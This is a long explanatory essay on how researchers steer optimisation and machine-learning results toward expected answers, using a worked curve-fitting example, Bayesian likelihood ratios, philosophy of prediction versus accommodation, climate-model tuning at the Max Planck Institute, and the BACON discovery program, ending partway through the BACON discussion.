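# Steering a Learning Process Toward the Expected Answer: Why It Invalidates the Result and How to Detect It

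## What it means to steer a learning process toward an expected answer

Optimisation is the search for the settings that make a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. A computer usually starts from some settings, computes the quantity, changes the settings slightly in a direction that improves it, and repeats this until no small change helps. The chosen quantity is the *objective*, which engineers call a loss if the program lowers it and a fitness or a reward if the program raises it. Machine learning is optimisation on examples. To build a program that finds tumours in X-rays, engineers collect images that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels. A scientist who fits a curve to measurements adjusts two or three numbers in the same way.

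People who run a learning process usually have an answer in mind before they start, so the output can come from them instead of from the process. A *learned result* is an output that people credit to the optimisation process and its data. *Supplied knowledge* is information about the answer that came from the designer rather than from the data or the search. *Steering* is any choice that pushes an optimisation toward an answer because the designer expects or wants that answer. For example, throwing out a temperature reading because it disagrees with the theory is steering, but it would be ordinary care if the reason were a broken thermometer. An outside observer can't tell the two apart, and the person making the choice may not be able to either.

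### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures two quantities, x and y, and believes that y grows as a power of x, so that y = x^b for some unknown exponent b. Let d be the value of b that best fits the data. Her data loss is (b − d)², which is zero when b equals d and grows as b moves away from d. A program that minimises this loss returns d, whatever value d has.

Her theory predicts 1.5. Perhaps her early fits jumped about and she wanted to hold b in a sensible range. In any case she adds a second term, and the objective becomes

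L(b) = (b − d)² + 9(b − 1.5)²

At the minimum the slope of this curve is zero, so 2(b − d) + 18(b − 1.5) = 0. Collecting terms gives 10b = d + 13.5, and therefore

b = (d + 13.5) / 10

This is a weighted average, one part data and nine parts expectation. Data that favour 1.2 yield 1.47, data that favour 1.0 yield 1.45, and data that favour 2.0 yield 1.55. Doubling x doubles y when the exponent is 1.0 and quadruples y when it is 2.0, yet the program reports nearly the same law for both.

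This would fool people because the optimiser really ran on real measurements, and nobody typed in 1.5 as the answer. The output even misses the prediction slightly, which makes it look more like a measurement. A colleague who knows about the second term can undo its effect using d = 10b − 13.5, which turns 1.47 back into 1.2. But someone told only that the exponent "came out at about 1.5" can't recover d, since any value between 1.0 and 2.0 would give that result.

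Any weight above zero steers the answer. With a weight of w, the data's share of the answer is 1/(1 + w), which is half at a weight of 1, a tenth at 9, and a hundredth at 99.

### Three claims that one result can support

Someone who announces an exponent of 1.47 could be claiming that the formula predicts new cases accurately, that the system learned the exponent by itself, or that y in the real world grows roughly as x to the power 1.5.

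Steering can leave the first claim intact but undermine the support for the other two. Suppose the theory is right, the real exponent is 1.5, and the data favoured 1.2 only because the instrument was poor. Then the steered formula predicts new cases better than an unsteered fit would have. The claim that the system learned the exponent is still false, because the researcher supplied nine tenths of it. The claim about the world is true, but the fit gives hardly any reason to believe it, since the fit would have returned much the same number had the claim been false. If new measurements later agree with 1.47, the evidence comes from those measurements and not from the original run.

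Published machine learning research has its own cases of good performance credited to the wrong cause. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a re-examination by Melis and colleagues of a series of improvements that researchers had attributed to new network architectures. The gains were real, but they came from better tuning of hyper-parameters, the settings that people choose before training begins. Once every network had the same tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The re-examination doesn't settle whether the researchers favoured their own architectures because they expected them to win.

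A process can also learn the wrong thing from its data without any steering. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in course notes at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an unpublished student project that classified microscope images of biopsies as healthy or diseased. The classifier did extremely well under cross-validation, a procedure that trains on part of the data, tests on the rest and then rotates the parts, but it failed on genuinely new images. The pathologists had prepared the healthy and diseased samples in separate batches, one lit from the left and the other from the right. The classifier had learned the direction of the light, which was no use for telling sick tissue from healthy.

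### Why the expected answer is so tempting

Looking for bugs only when a program returns an unexpected answer is a problem. Checking a surprising answer is sensible, because quite often there is a bug. But the designer doesn't make the same check when the program returns the answer she expected, because it looks as if it works.

The researcher can also steer the exponent toward the expected 1.5 without the added term. Her first fit gives 1.2. She finds and removes a batch of readings from a badly calibrated sensor, and the fit moves to 1.3. She cuts points outside the range where the law should hold and gets 1.4. She gives the noisiest readings less weight, gets 1.48, and stops. She could defend each correction, but she never looked for errors that pushed the exponent up, so any such errors are still in the data. If the first fit had returned 1.5, she would have left the bad sensor's readings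 in as well.

Google's teaching material for machine-learning practitioners uses the term experimenter's bias for when a model builder keeps training a model until the result agrees with their original hypothesis. In its example, a practitioner who had a bad encounter with a toy poodle as a child builds a model to predict aggression in dogs. The model rates most toy poodles as fairly docile, so the practitioner retrains it several times, until it rates the smaller poodles as more violent. The example is invented and doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the harm comes from the decision to stop training when the model gives the expected answer.

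A designer who wants a particular answer seldom has to do anything outrageous to reach it, because even a simple predictive model involves many choices. Shalizi lists them in the Carnegie Mellon University notes: what exactly to predict, which variables to predict it from, what class of model to use, how to score the predictions, and which cases to include. His example is a study by Orben and Przybylski (2019) of whether teenagers' use of digital technology predicts their well-being. One survey alone allowed 372 defensible combinations of such choices.

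A related idea in psychology is the observer-expectancy effect, in which a researcher's expectations unintentionally influence the subjects' behaviour or the interpretation of the data. The standard example is the horse Clever Hans. In work that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1966, experimenters asked people to rate how successful the person in a portrait was. Experimenters who expected high ratings collected clearly higher ones than those who expected low ratings. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because errors in the same direction don't average out. More generally, expectations can shape how researchers structure, conduct and interpret an experiment (Codington-Lacerte, 2024, *Experimenter's bias*). A designer's expectation reaches a curve-fitting program through edits to the data, the settings and the code, rather than through tone of voice.

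### Names that assume the conclusion

Expectations also get in through vocabulary. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his own field for using what he called wishful mnemonics. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a commentary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes these as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, as opposed to what it does. In a passage reproduced in Mitchell's (2021) *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the researcher can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

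The name of a term in an optimisation affects what the designer notices, even though it doesn't change the arithmetic. If the researcher had called her second term "stability correction", she might have forgotten within a month that it contained her prediction. She would have been less likely to forget if she had called it "nine times the squared distance from my guess".

Mitchell extends the point from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when a program beats the human score, the press reports that computers read better than people. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of one "reading comprehension" task, built on news passages, that tested much less than its name implied. A single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required combining several.

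McDermott's remedy deals only with labels, and renaming the main loop doesn't change the impression a program's output gives. A language model produces fluent, apt sentences on almost any subject, and people ordinarily take such sentences as signs of belief and understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the resulting problem as a possible mismatch between the strength of that impression and the evidence for the capacities behind it.

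### Cheating and honest self-deception

People can steer a learning process deliberately or by accident. In the Carnegie Mellon University notes, Shalizi mentions entrants in prediction contests who reverse-engineered the test set to win. He also lists a mistake that careful people often make, which is to rescale every variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 using the whole data set before setting the test cases aside. This lets a little information about the test cases into the training, though whoever does it probably thinks of it as routine data preparation. Google's poodle story includes both kinds of steering. The practitioner knowingly retrains the model in one version, and in another unconsciously discards the features that suggested small dogs were docile when preparing the data.

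Unnoticed steering deserves more attention than fraud, if only because good intentions don't prevent it. McDermott ended his paper by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls of a difficult field. Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott also admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. Lipton and Steinhardt admit much the same and give examples from their own papers.

Whether the researcher steered deliberately or without noticing matters a great deal for how to treat her, but it doesn't affect how to treat the number, because b = (d + 13.5)/10 doesn't depend on her motives. Her sincere assurance that she did not steer is weak evidence, since she would give it just as sincerely if she had steered without noticing. Records of what she did and in what order are more useful.

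### Why supplied knowledge is not a fault in itself

A good designer still supplies some assumptions, because a learner with none cannot learn much. A calculation in the Carnegie Mellon University notes illustrates this. Suppose a billion examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on each of p features. With one feature, about ten million examples lie within 0.005 of the midpoint. With four features, about ten lie that close on all four. With ten features, the expected number is 10⁻¹¹, effectively none, so a method that predicts by averaging nearby examples has nothing to average.

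Cleverer methods do not avoid this problem in general. If the learner assumes only that the true relationship is reasonably smooth, the best error it can guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+p)), where n is the number of examples and p is the number of features. Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature, and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as much with 100 features. Avoiding this requires ruling out some relationships before looking at any data. If the learner assumes a straight line, for instance, the error falls in proportion to p/n, which is much faster, but only if the true relationship is a straight line. Otherwise, part of the error remains however much data the learner gets.

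So every working system contains supplied knowledge, and the useful question is how much of the reported answer that knowledge accounts for. The assumption that y is a power of x is supplied knowledge, but it leaves the exponent free. If the data had favoured an exponent higher by 1, the output would have been higher by 1 without the added term and by 0.1 with it.

Even adding that term could be good practice. Suppose nine earlier experiments, each as precise as this one, had averaged 1.5. Then (d + 13.5)/10 is the average of all ten, and 1.47 is a better estimate than 1.2. The researcher would be right to use it, but wrong to write that *her data* gave an exponent of 1.47, because that figure also depends on the earlier results she built in. Anyone who then averaged her figure with the older ones would count the nine old experiments twice.

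### Where supplied knowledge enters

The number 1.5 could have reached the output by many other routes. The places to check, with the same example in each, are these:

- The inputs, the representation and the training schedule. The researcher can leave out readings that favour 1.2, hand the program a column that already contains x to the power 1.5, or halt the training as b passes 1.5.
- The objective, as with the term 9(b − 1.5)².
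- The template and the starting point. A *template* is a guess at the answer against which a researcher aligns or selects data before computing the answer. Here she might keep only the readings that lie near a curve with exponent 1.5. Or she might start the search at 1.5 and allow it only a few steps.
- The choice among runs and settings. She makes twenty fits with slightly different settings and reports the one closest to 1.5.
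- Answers in the data, and help from people or software. *Leakage* is information reaching a system in training that it should not have when someone tests or uses it. Perhaps an assistant once filled the gaps in the table with values from the theoretical curve. Help can come from a person who corrects odd outputs, or from the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it input, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness that rounds exponents to the nearest half turns 1.3 into 1.5.

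Searching the code for the number 1.5 would find the added term and the starting point, but not the discarded readings or the nineteen fits she never reported.

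## Why a steered result is weak evidence

A result supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A result with a ratio of 1 was equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

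Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false.

### The same match with and without steering

Suppose a reader gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A laboratory then runs a learning process, and the output matches the hypothesis. Suppose also that, without steering, the chance of a match is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The match then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and the new probability is 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69.

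Now suppose the designer steered the run, so that a match has probability 0.99 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so a match raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.275 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.22. The reader learns almost nothing from the match, even though the output may be identical to that of an unsteered run.

Steering weakens the evidence almost entirely by making a match more likely when the hypothesis is false. It raised the chance of a match from 0.1 to 0.9 if the hypothesis is false, but only from 0.9 to 0.99 if it is true. A designer who thinks she is only helping a true hypothesis through a noisy run overlooks how much she would also help a false one.

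Readers seldom know whether a designer steered the learning process. If they think steering is 50% likely, they can estimate the probability of a match by averaging the steered and unsteered cases. This gives 0.945 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.89.

| Chance that the designer steered | Match if true | Match if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a match |
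|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.18 | 5.05 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

Even a 10% suspicion of steering reduces the ratio by almost half, so a reader can discount a result heavily without believing that anyone did anything wrong. The match itself should also make the reader more suspicious. With these numbers, a steered run produces a match 92% of the time and an unsteered one 26% of the time, so a reader who initially thought it 50% likely that the designer steered the run should raise that to 78% after seeing the match.

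Steering only when an unsteered run gives the wrong answer is hardly better than steering every run. If the hypothesis is true, the unsteered run matches the expected answer 90% of the time and steering produces a match in 99% of the remaining cases, for a total of 0.999. If the hypothesis is false, the unsteered run matches 10% of the time and steering produces a match in 90% of the remaining cases, for a total of 0.91. The ratio of the two totals is 1.10, the same as when every run is steered.

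Repeating the steered experiment does not help much either. It would take about 23 independent steered matches to provide as much evidence as one unsteered match, because 1.1^23 is about 9. If the laboratories all use the same steered software, their matches are not independent, and even 23 are not enough.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones are often hard to get. The important one is the chance of a match when the hypothesis is false. A designer can sometimes estimate it by running the whole procedure on data that contain no answer.

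### When a steered run still disagrees

Steering weakens the evidence from a match much more than the evidence from a mismatch. If a designer pushed hard for an answer and didn't get it, that is a good reason to doubt the answer. In the steered case above, the output fails to match with probability 0.01 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 0.1, so a mismatch lowers the reader's probability from 0.2 to 0.024. An unsteered mismatch is about equally strong evidence, with a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11.

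But steered runs seldom produce this evidence. In a hundred trials of a false hypothesis, the unsteered procedure gives about 90 mismatches and the steered procedure gives about 10, so the designer who steers misses about 80 warnings.

The ratio of 0.1 also requires mismatches to be rarer when the hypothesis is true. If steering is so strong that the output matches 99% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, a mismatch has a ratio of 1 and probably means that the program crashed.

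### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a closely related problem since the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "accommodation" for building a theory to fit evidence already in hand, and "predictivism" for the view that evidence counts for more when the theory predicted it. William Whewell defended a strong version of predictivism, holding that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists shouldn't make much of them.

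A theorist who accommodates adjusts the theory to fit the data. Steering is slightly different, because the designer adjusts the run to produce the expected answer. Much of the argument about accommodation still applies, since in both cases theory and output may agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the truth.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that the danger is fudging. A theorist who must explain an awkward fact may accept a hypothesis that fits badly with everything else, whereas one who hasn't seen the fact can't fudge a theory to fit it. The standard example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. When they found that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

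Readers can object to a fudge as visible as negative weight without considering how it came about. Knowing that a theorist built her theory around the data is still a useful warning sign, even though the defect is in the theory and not in its history. Lipton's reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that scientists judge the coherence of their own theories badly, so a theorist may sincerely find her patch natural when her colleagues would not.

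John Worrall's work concerns *use-novelty*, where evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. His mature view is more careful than the common summary of it, which is that data used to build a theory cannot also support it. He divides a theory into a core claim and free parameters, which are numbers the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine that light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands then support the claim that *if* light is a wave, sodium light has that wavelength, but they don't support the claim that light is a wave, because the physicist assumed it in the calculation. If the theory with that wavelength filled in then correctly predicts the pattern from a single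 slit, that second pattern supports the core as well.

Worrall also thinks the question is whether a theorist *needed* the data to reach the theory, rather than whether she used them. For example, planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the sky. This follows directly from the Copernican idea that the Earth moves and periodically passes other planets, whereas Ptolemaic astronomers had to add and adjust extra circles to account for it. Astronomers had known about the reversals for centuries, but on Worrall's account the reversals still supported Copernicus's theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

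A third diagnosis is overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to particular data that it captures their random errors. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a guard against this. They imagine two scientists with the same data, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms her theory from the early part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. If Penny had fitted the random errors in the early data, her predictions would probably have failed, so her success is evidence that she did not. Annie's good fit is not evidence of this, because her theory could fit the data well by capturing their random errors.

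A reader who can inspect both theories has a more direct check. Hitchcock and Sober rely on the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the family's best curve gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with 2 parameters has a log probability of −50, and a wavy curve with 10 parameters has −45. The scores are −52 and −55, so the line should predict better even though it fits worse. When a reader can compute and compare these scores, or when Penny and Annie propose the same theory, Hitchcock and Sober give no further weight to who predicted what.

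### The argument that history should not matter

The opposing view is that support is a relation between a theory and the data, so how someone reached the theory does not affect how well the data support it. A formula fits a set of measurements equally well whether its inventor calculated it, found it by trial and error or dreamed it. Jarrett Leplin, one of several philosophers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, could not see how a theorist's hopes and expectations could affect the standing of her theory.

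John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He explained that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and people mistakenly credit the timing for the support those reasons provide. A pure guess is no better supported by the evidence for having been made first.

Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the extreme rule that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket and puts it back, 1,000 times. If 300 of the draws are black, the natural hypothesis is that about 30% of the tickets are black. That hypothesis came from the draws, yet they support it very well, and nobody would insist on another 1,000 draws before believing it.

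Ronald Giere defended the extreme rule by arguing that facts used to build a hypothesis could not have refuted it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found an ambiguity in this argument. A fit may be certain *whatever the data are*, or certain *whether or not the hypothesis is true*, and only the second makes the fit worthless as evidence. In her example, a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores. The result would fit the scores whatever they were, but a wrong average would not fit them, so the scores support the teacher's result as strongly as any evidence could.

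Mayo's distinction separates ordinary fitting from steering. The exponent from an ordinary fit changes with the data, but the program with the added term kept its exponent close to 1.5. That exponent was therefore nearly certain to agree with the theory, whether or not the theory was true.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In 1919, two expeditions measured how much the Sun bent passing starlight, which Einstein's theory put at 1.75 arcseconds. Each expedition produced a result that supported him, but a third result, from the expedition to Sobral in Brazil, did not. The astronomers rejected it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers the rejection legitimate because the evidence severely tested the claim that the mirror was damaged. Hudson (2003) disputes this on historical grounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether the rejection was steering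 depends partly on whether the astronomers would have examined the mirror as closely if its images had agreed with Einstein.

### Whether the two views conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the likelihoods describe the whole procedure. Suppose one reader of a laboratory's result has all the raw data, including what the laboratory discarded. She can compute how probable those data are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, without knowing what the designer hoped for. A second reader has only the announcement of a match. His evidence is that this laboratory, working in this way, announced a match, and he can't find the probability of that without knowing how the laboratory worked. Support is still a relation between hypothesis and evidence for both readers, but they have different evidence.

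In an example from Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have made the same prediction about toss 100, but only the second person's deserves much confidence. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so it is far more likely that the second person has a method that works. The first person's list matches the same 99 tosses, but it was copied from them, so the match is no evidence of an ability to predict.

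In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who merely watched them is then about as believable as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern without relying on the forecaster's success. Similarly, in machine learning, the less a reader can inspect directly, the more she has to rely on the history of the run.

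This also explains why it is wrong to lie about having predicted something. *State of the field* describes a scientist who claims to predict data she has already gathered, and reports Michael Gardner's view that such a lie would be similar to fabricating results. In the numbers used earlier, readers who believed her would multiply their odds by 9 when they should multiply them by something closer to 1.1.

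Some disagreement remains. Roger White argues that successful prediction keeps some extra value even for a fully informed scientist, because nobody is completely sure that their instruments and standards of evidence are reliable, and a successful prediction is evidence that they are. *Tour II* (2020), part of Mayo's work on statistical testing, describes a tension between seeking a logic of confirmation and ruling out poor tests and ad hoc hypotheses. This tension is a fair criticism of any calculation that includes only the hypothesis and the reported data. It is a weaker criticism of one that also includes the procedure, although it may be very hard to describe a real procedure accurately enough to put numbers on it.

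A public prediction prevents a scientist from changing her theory afterwards to fit the result, but it also gives her a motive to steer the run toward the result she predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Dellsen that accommodation can be *better* evidence than prediction, because a scientist who has not committed herself to a prediction has less reason to manipulate or fabricate data.

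### A climate model that its builders tuned to match the record

Climate scientists have to deal with this problem openly, because they already know how the Earth has warmed when they build a model to simulate it. A global climate model can't represent every cloud, so it contains simplified formulas with adjustable numbers. Tuning, or calibration, means choosing those numbers to bring the model's output closer to observations.

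*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives an unusually frank account of how this was done at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. The main quantity was the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The institute's previous model had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and already warmed more over the twentieth century than the Earth did. When the team corrected some programming errors, the sensitivity rose to about 7 °C, because low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, were dissolving too readily as the simulated climate warmed.

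The team didn't want to put the errors back, and at the time had no plans to add the cooling effects that could have offset the extra warming. They decided to bring the sensitivity down to about 3 K so the model would better match the temperature record. Measuring sensitivity the usual way takes weeks or months of computing, so they estimated it by running the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years, running it again with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and comparing the planet's energy balance in the two runs. This took one night, so they could track the sensitivity as they changed the settings.

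The most effective setting controlled how much the rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. Increasing it tenfold removed most of the problem, but later changes pushed the estimated sensitivity back up to nearly 5 K. The team found which settings were responsible, but had to compromise because some remedies left the Arctic sea ice too thin or tropical land too dry. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. In 100 simulations of the historical period, the average followed the observed long-term warming very well, and the observed temperature only occasionally fell outside their range.

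That match can't show that the model's physics would have reproduced the warming without tuning. The team had seen the record, rejected a version that was bound to miss it, and continued until they had one that fitted. A model with serious errors elsewhere could have been made to fit in the same way. The model's sensitivity of 2.8 K is also not an independent estimate of the Earth's. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that the 3 K target expressed the team's collective experience in 2014 and did not come from a deep analysis of either the historical warming or the Earth's true sensitivity. The finished model is therefore not new evidence for a figure near 3 K.

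A simplified formula shows how a wrong model can match the record. Warming is roughly

T = F / (f + h)

where F is the change in heating, f is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and h represents the heat that passes into the deep ocean for each degree. The values for the finished model are f = 1.65 and h = 0.96, which add up to 2.61. A sensitivity of 7 K corresponds to f = 0.85 and a sum of 1.81, so the same heating produces 44% more warming. But if F is 31% smaller, the two models warm equally. Modellers can reduce F by assuming stronger cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, because nobody knows their effect precisely. The total warming can't tell a modeller which combination is right.

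Other modelling centres may steer less openly. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 centres in which 35% said twentieth-century warming was an important target during development, and 30% said they would not consider it at all. The Hamburg team had not explicitly tuned to the warming record before, but they acknowledge that it may have influenced them anyway. While preparing the previous model, they decided not to change settings they thought would alter the response of clouds. For years, they also saw little reason to add some uncertain aerosol effects, since the warming looked reasonable without them. If centres tend to discard models with high sensitivity, which Mauritsen and Roeckner consider possible but can't establish, agreement among the remaining models is weaker evidence than it looks.

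### Whether the same data can calibrate and confirm

Many climate scientists conclude from this kind of problem that modellers need separate data for tuning a model and for testing it. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue instead, in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, that using the same data for both, which critics call double-counting, can be good reasoning.

They distinguish two forms of double-counting. In double-counting I, a scientist uses data to favour one version of a model over another version of the same model, which is what calibration is. In double-counting II, the same data also favour one whole family of models over another. Bayes' theorem allows this, although it seems more suspicious.

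Their illustration compares a family of straight lines, y = αt + β, with a family of curves, y = αt² + β. In both families α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 16 versions of each, and random error is added to every reading. The probability that a family gives to the data is the average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand:

P(data | lines) = the sum, over all 16 lines, of P(data | that line) × P(that line | lines)

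For example, suppose the readings at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the random error has a standard deviation of 1, and all versions of a family are equally plausible at the start. The best line, y = 2t + 1, passes through every point and ends up with 57% of the probability within its family. The best curve, y = t² + 1, misses the last reading by 3. Averaged over all 16 versions of each family, the readings are about 250 times more probable under the lines than under the curves. The same three readings have set α and β and strongly supported the straight-line family, without being counted twice.

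The averaging makes this fair because a family that can fit almost anything has to spread its probability over many versions, most of which will fit any particular data badly. If a researcher reports only the best version of her favourite family, she leaves out the ones that fit badly. If she also removes readings that lie far from a line, the formula no longer describes what she did, and the figure of 250 is wrong.

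Climate scientists do use data in this way. Steele and Werndl describe a study in which Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to estimate climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling, and every version in the best-performing group included natural influences. The same temperatures therefore narrowed the range for aerosol cooling and favoured the models with natural influences.

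According to Steele and Werndl, the real mistake is to update on the same evidence twice. They imagine a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some hair found at a murder scene. She can't then cite the earring and hair as further confirmation. With the numbers from the start of this section, a match with a ratio of 9 raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.69. Counting the same match twice multiplies the odds by 81 and gives 0.95. A modeller makes the detective's mistake if she considers only models that she already knows fit the record, treats them as equally plausible for that reason, and then counts the fit as new support.

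This defence covers part of what the Hamburg team did. They could properly use past warming to prefer a version with a sensitivity of 3 K over an otherwise identical one with 7 K, which would have warmed too much. But the final match doesn't necessarily support the model against *every* alternative. Showing that it does would require estimating the probability of the record if none of the available models is right, and Steele and Werndl stress how hard it is to estimate a probability under a hypothesis that nobody can specify. Some climate scientists also doubt that past temperatures are much of a guide to a future climate unlike any on record. Reserving some past data for testing would not solve either problem.

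This is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mathias Frisch (2015) holds, against Steele and Werndl, that prediction does have an advantage in judging climate models, at least as a sign of other virtues. Steele and Werndl have since partly accepted the intuition behind separate data, finding in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) that cross-validation preserves part of it. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the blanket rule against double-counting too crude, which seems right. The rule forbids the harmless calculation with lines and curves, and it doesn't protect a reader if the designer looked at the separate data before choosing what to report.

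### What the tuned model can still fail

The Hamburg team adjusted the model to improve its overall warming, but its other outputs could still be wrong. Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual cloud responses that together determine the model's sensitivity, so other researchers can compare these responses with independent estimates. They also suggest building versions of the model with deliberately extreme sensitivities and testing them against evidence of ancient climates.

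The timing of the warming is also useful evidence. Using a simple model with two ocean layers, Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated that a sensitivity of 7 K would have produced about 0.5 K more warming than observed. Raising the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre made the total warming match observations, but left the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming kept increasing, so the cooling could not offset the extra warming in every decade. This is evidence against that combination of sensitivity and aerosol cooling, but not against every model with a high sensitivity, because the geographical pattern of warming could also hold temperatures down for a time without changing the eventual rise.

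An output that nobody tuned can still be a poor test. With the standard settings, the same two-layer calculation had the Earth absorbing 0.76 watts per square metre more than it released in 2011. With high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling, the figure was 0.80. The observed estimate for 2005 to 2015 was 0.71, give or take 0.10. Both results fall within that margin, so the measurement is little help in choosing between the two versions.

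## Checking the inputs, the representation and the training schedule

The Hamburg climate team changed numbers inside a model that already existed. A designer can influence a result earlier, by choosing what data a program receives, how it represents them and in what order it learns from them. By making these choices, the designer can solve much of the problem before the program starts.

To judge the result, a reader can list everything people supplied and what the program still had to find. Supplied knowledge is easy to miss because it often looks like routine preparation. The people who built the programs below were mostly open about what they put in, and the disagreements are about how much credit the programs deserve.

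### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built to find scientific laws in data. One of those laws was Kepler's third law. If D is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit it, then D³/P² is the same for every planet.

*Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes the rules BACON uses to look for a quantity that stays constant. When two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and when one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. If the result isn't constant, BACON treats it as a new variable and applies the same rules again.

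Modern values for three planets show how this leads to Kepler's law. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 1.8808 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is constant to within about a tenth of a percent. The rules contain no reference to planets, and nobody entered the exponents 3 and 2.

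But people had already chosen distance and period from everything else astronomers know about planets, such as their sizes, colours and moons. They had also cleaned the data. Astronomers see a planet as a point of light moving across the sky, and they need a good deal of theory to turn those positions into an average distance from the Sun. The distances also have to be accurate, because an error of 3% in one of them changes D³/P² by about 9%, which might make the program miss the constant.

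Only the exponents were left to find. If they are whole numbers from 1 to 3, there are only seven different laws of the form D^a/P^b = constant, because D²/P² and D³/P³ are constant whenever D/P is. Ten columns of planetary data would have given 45 pairs and 315 such laws, not counting laws that involve three columns.

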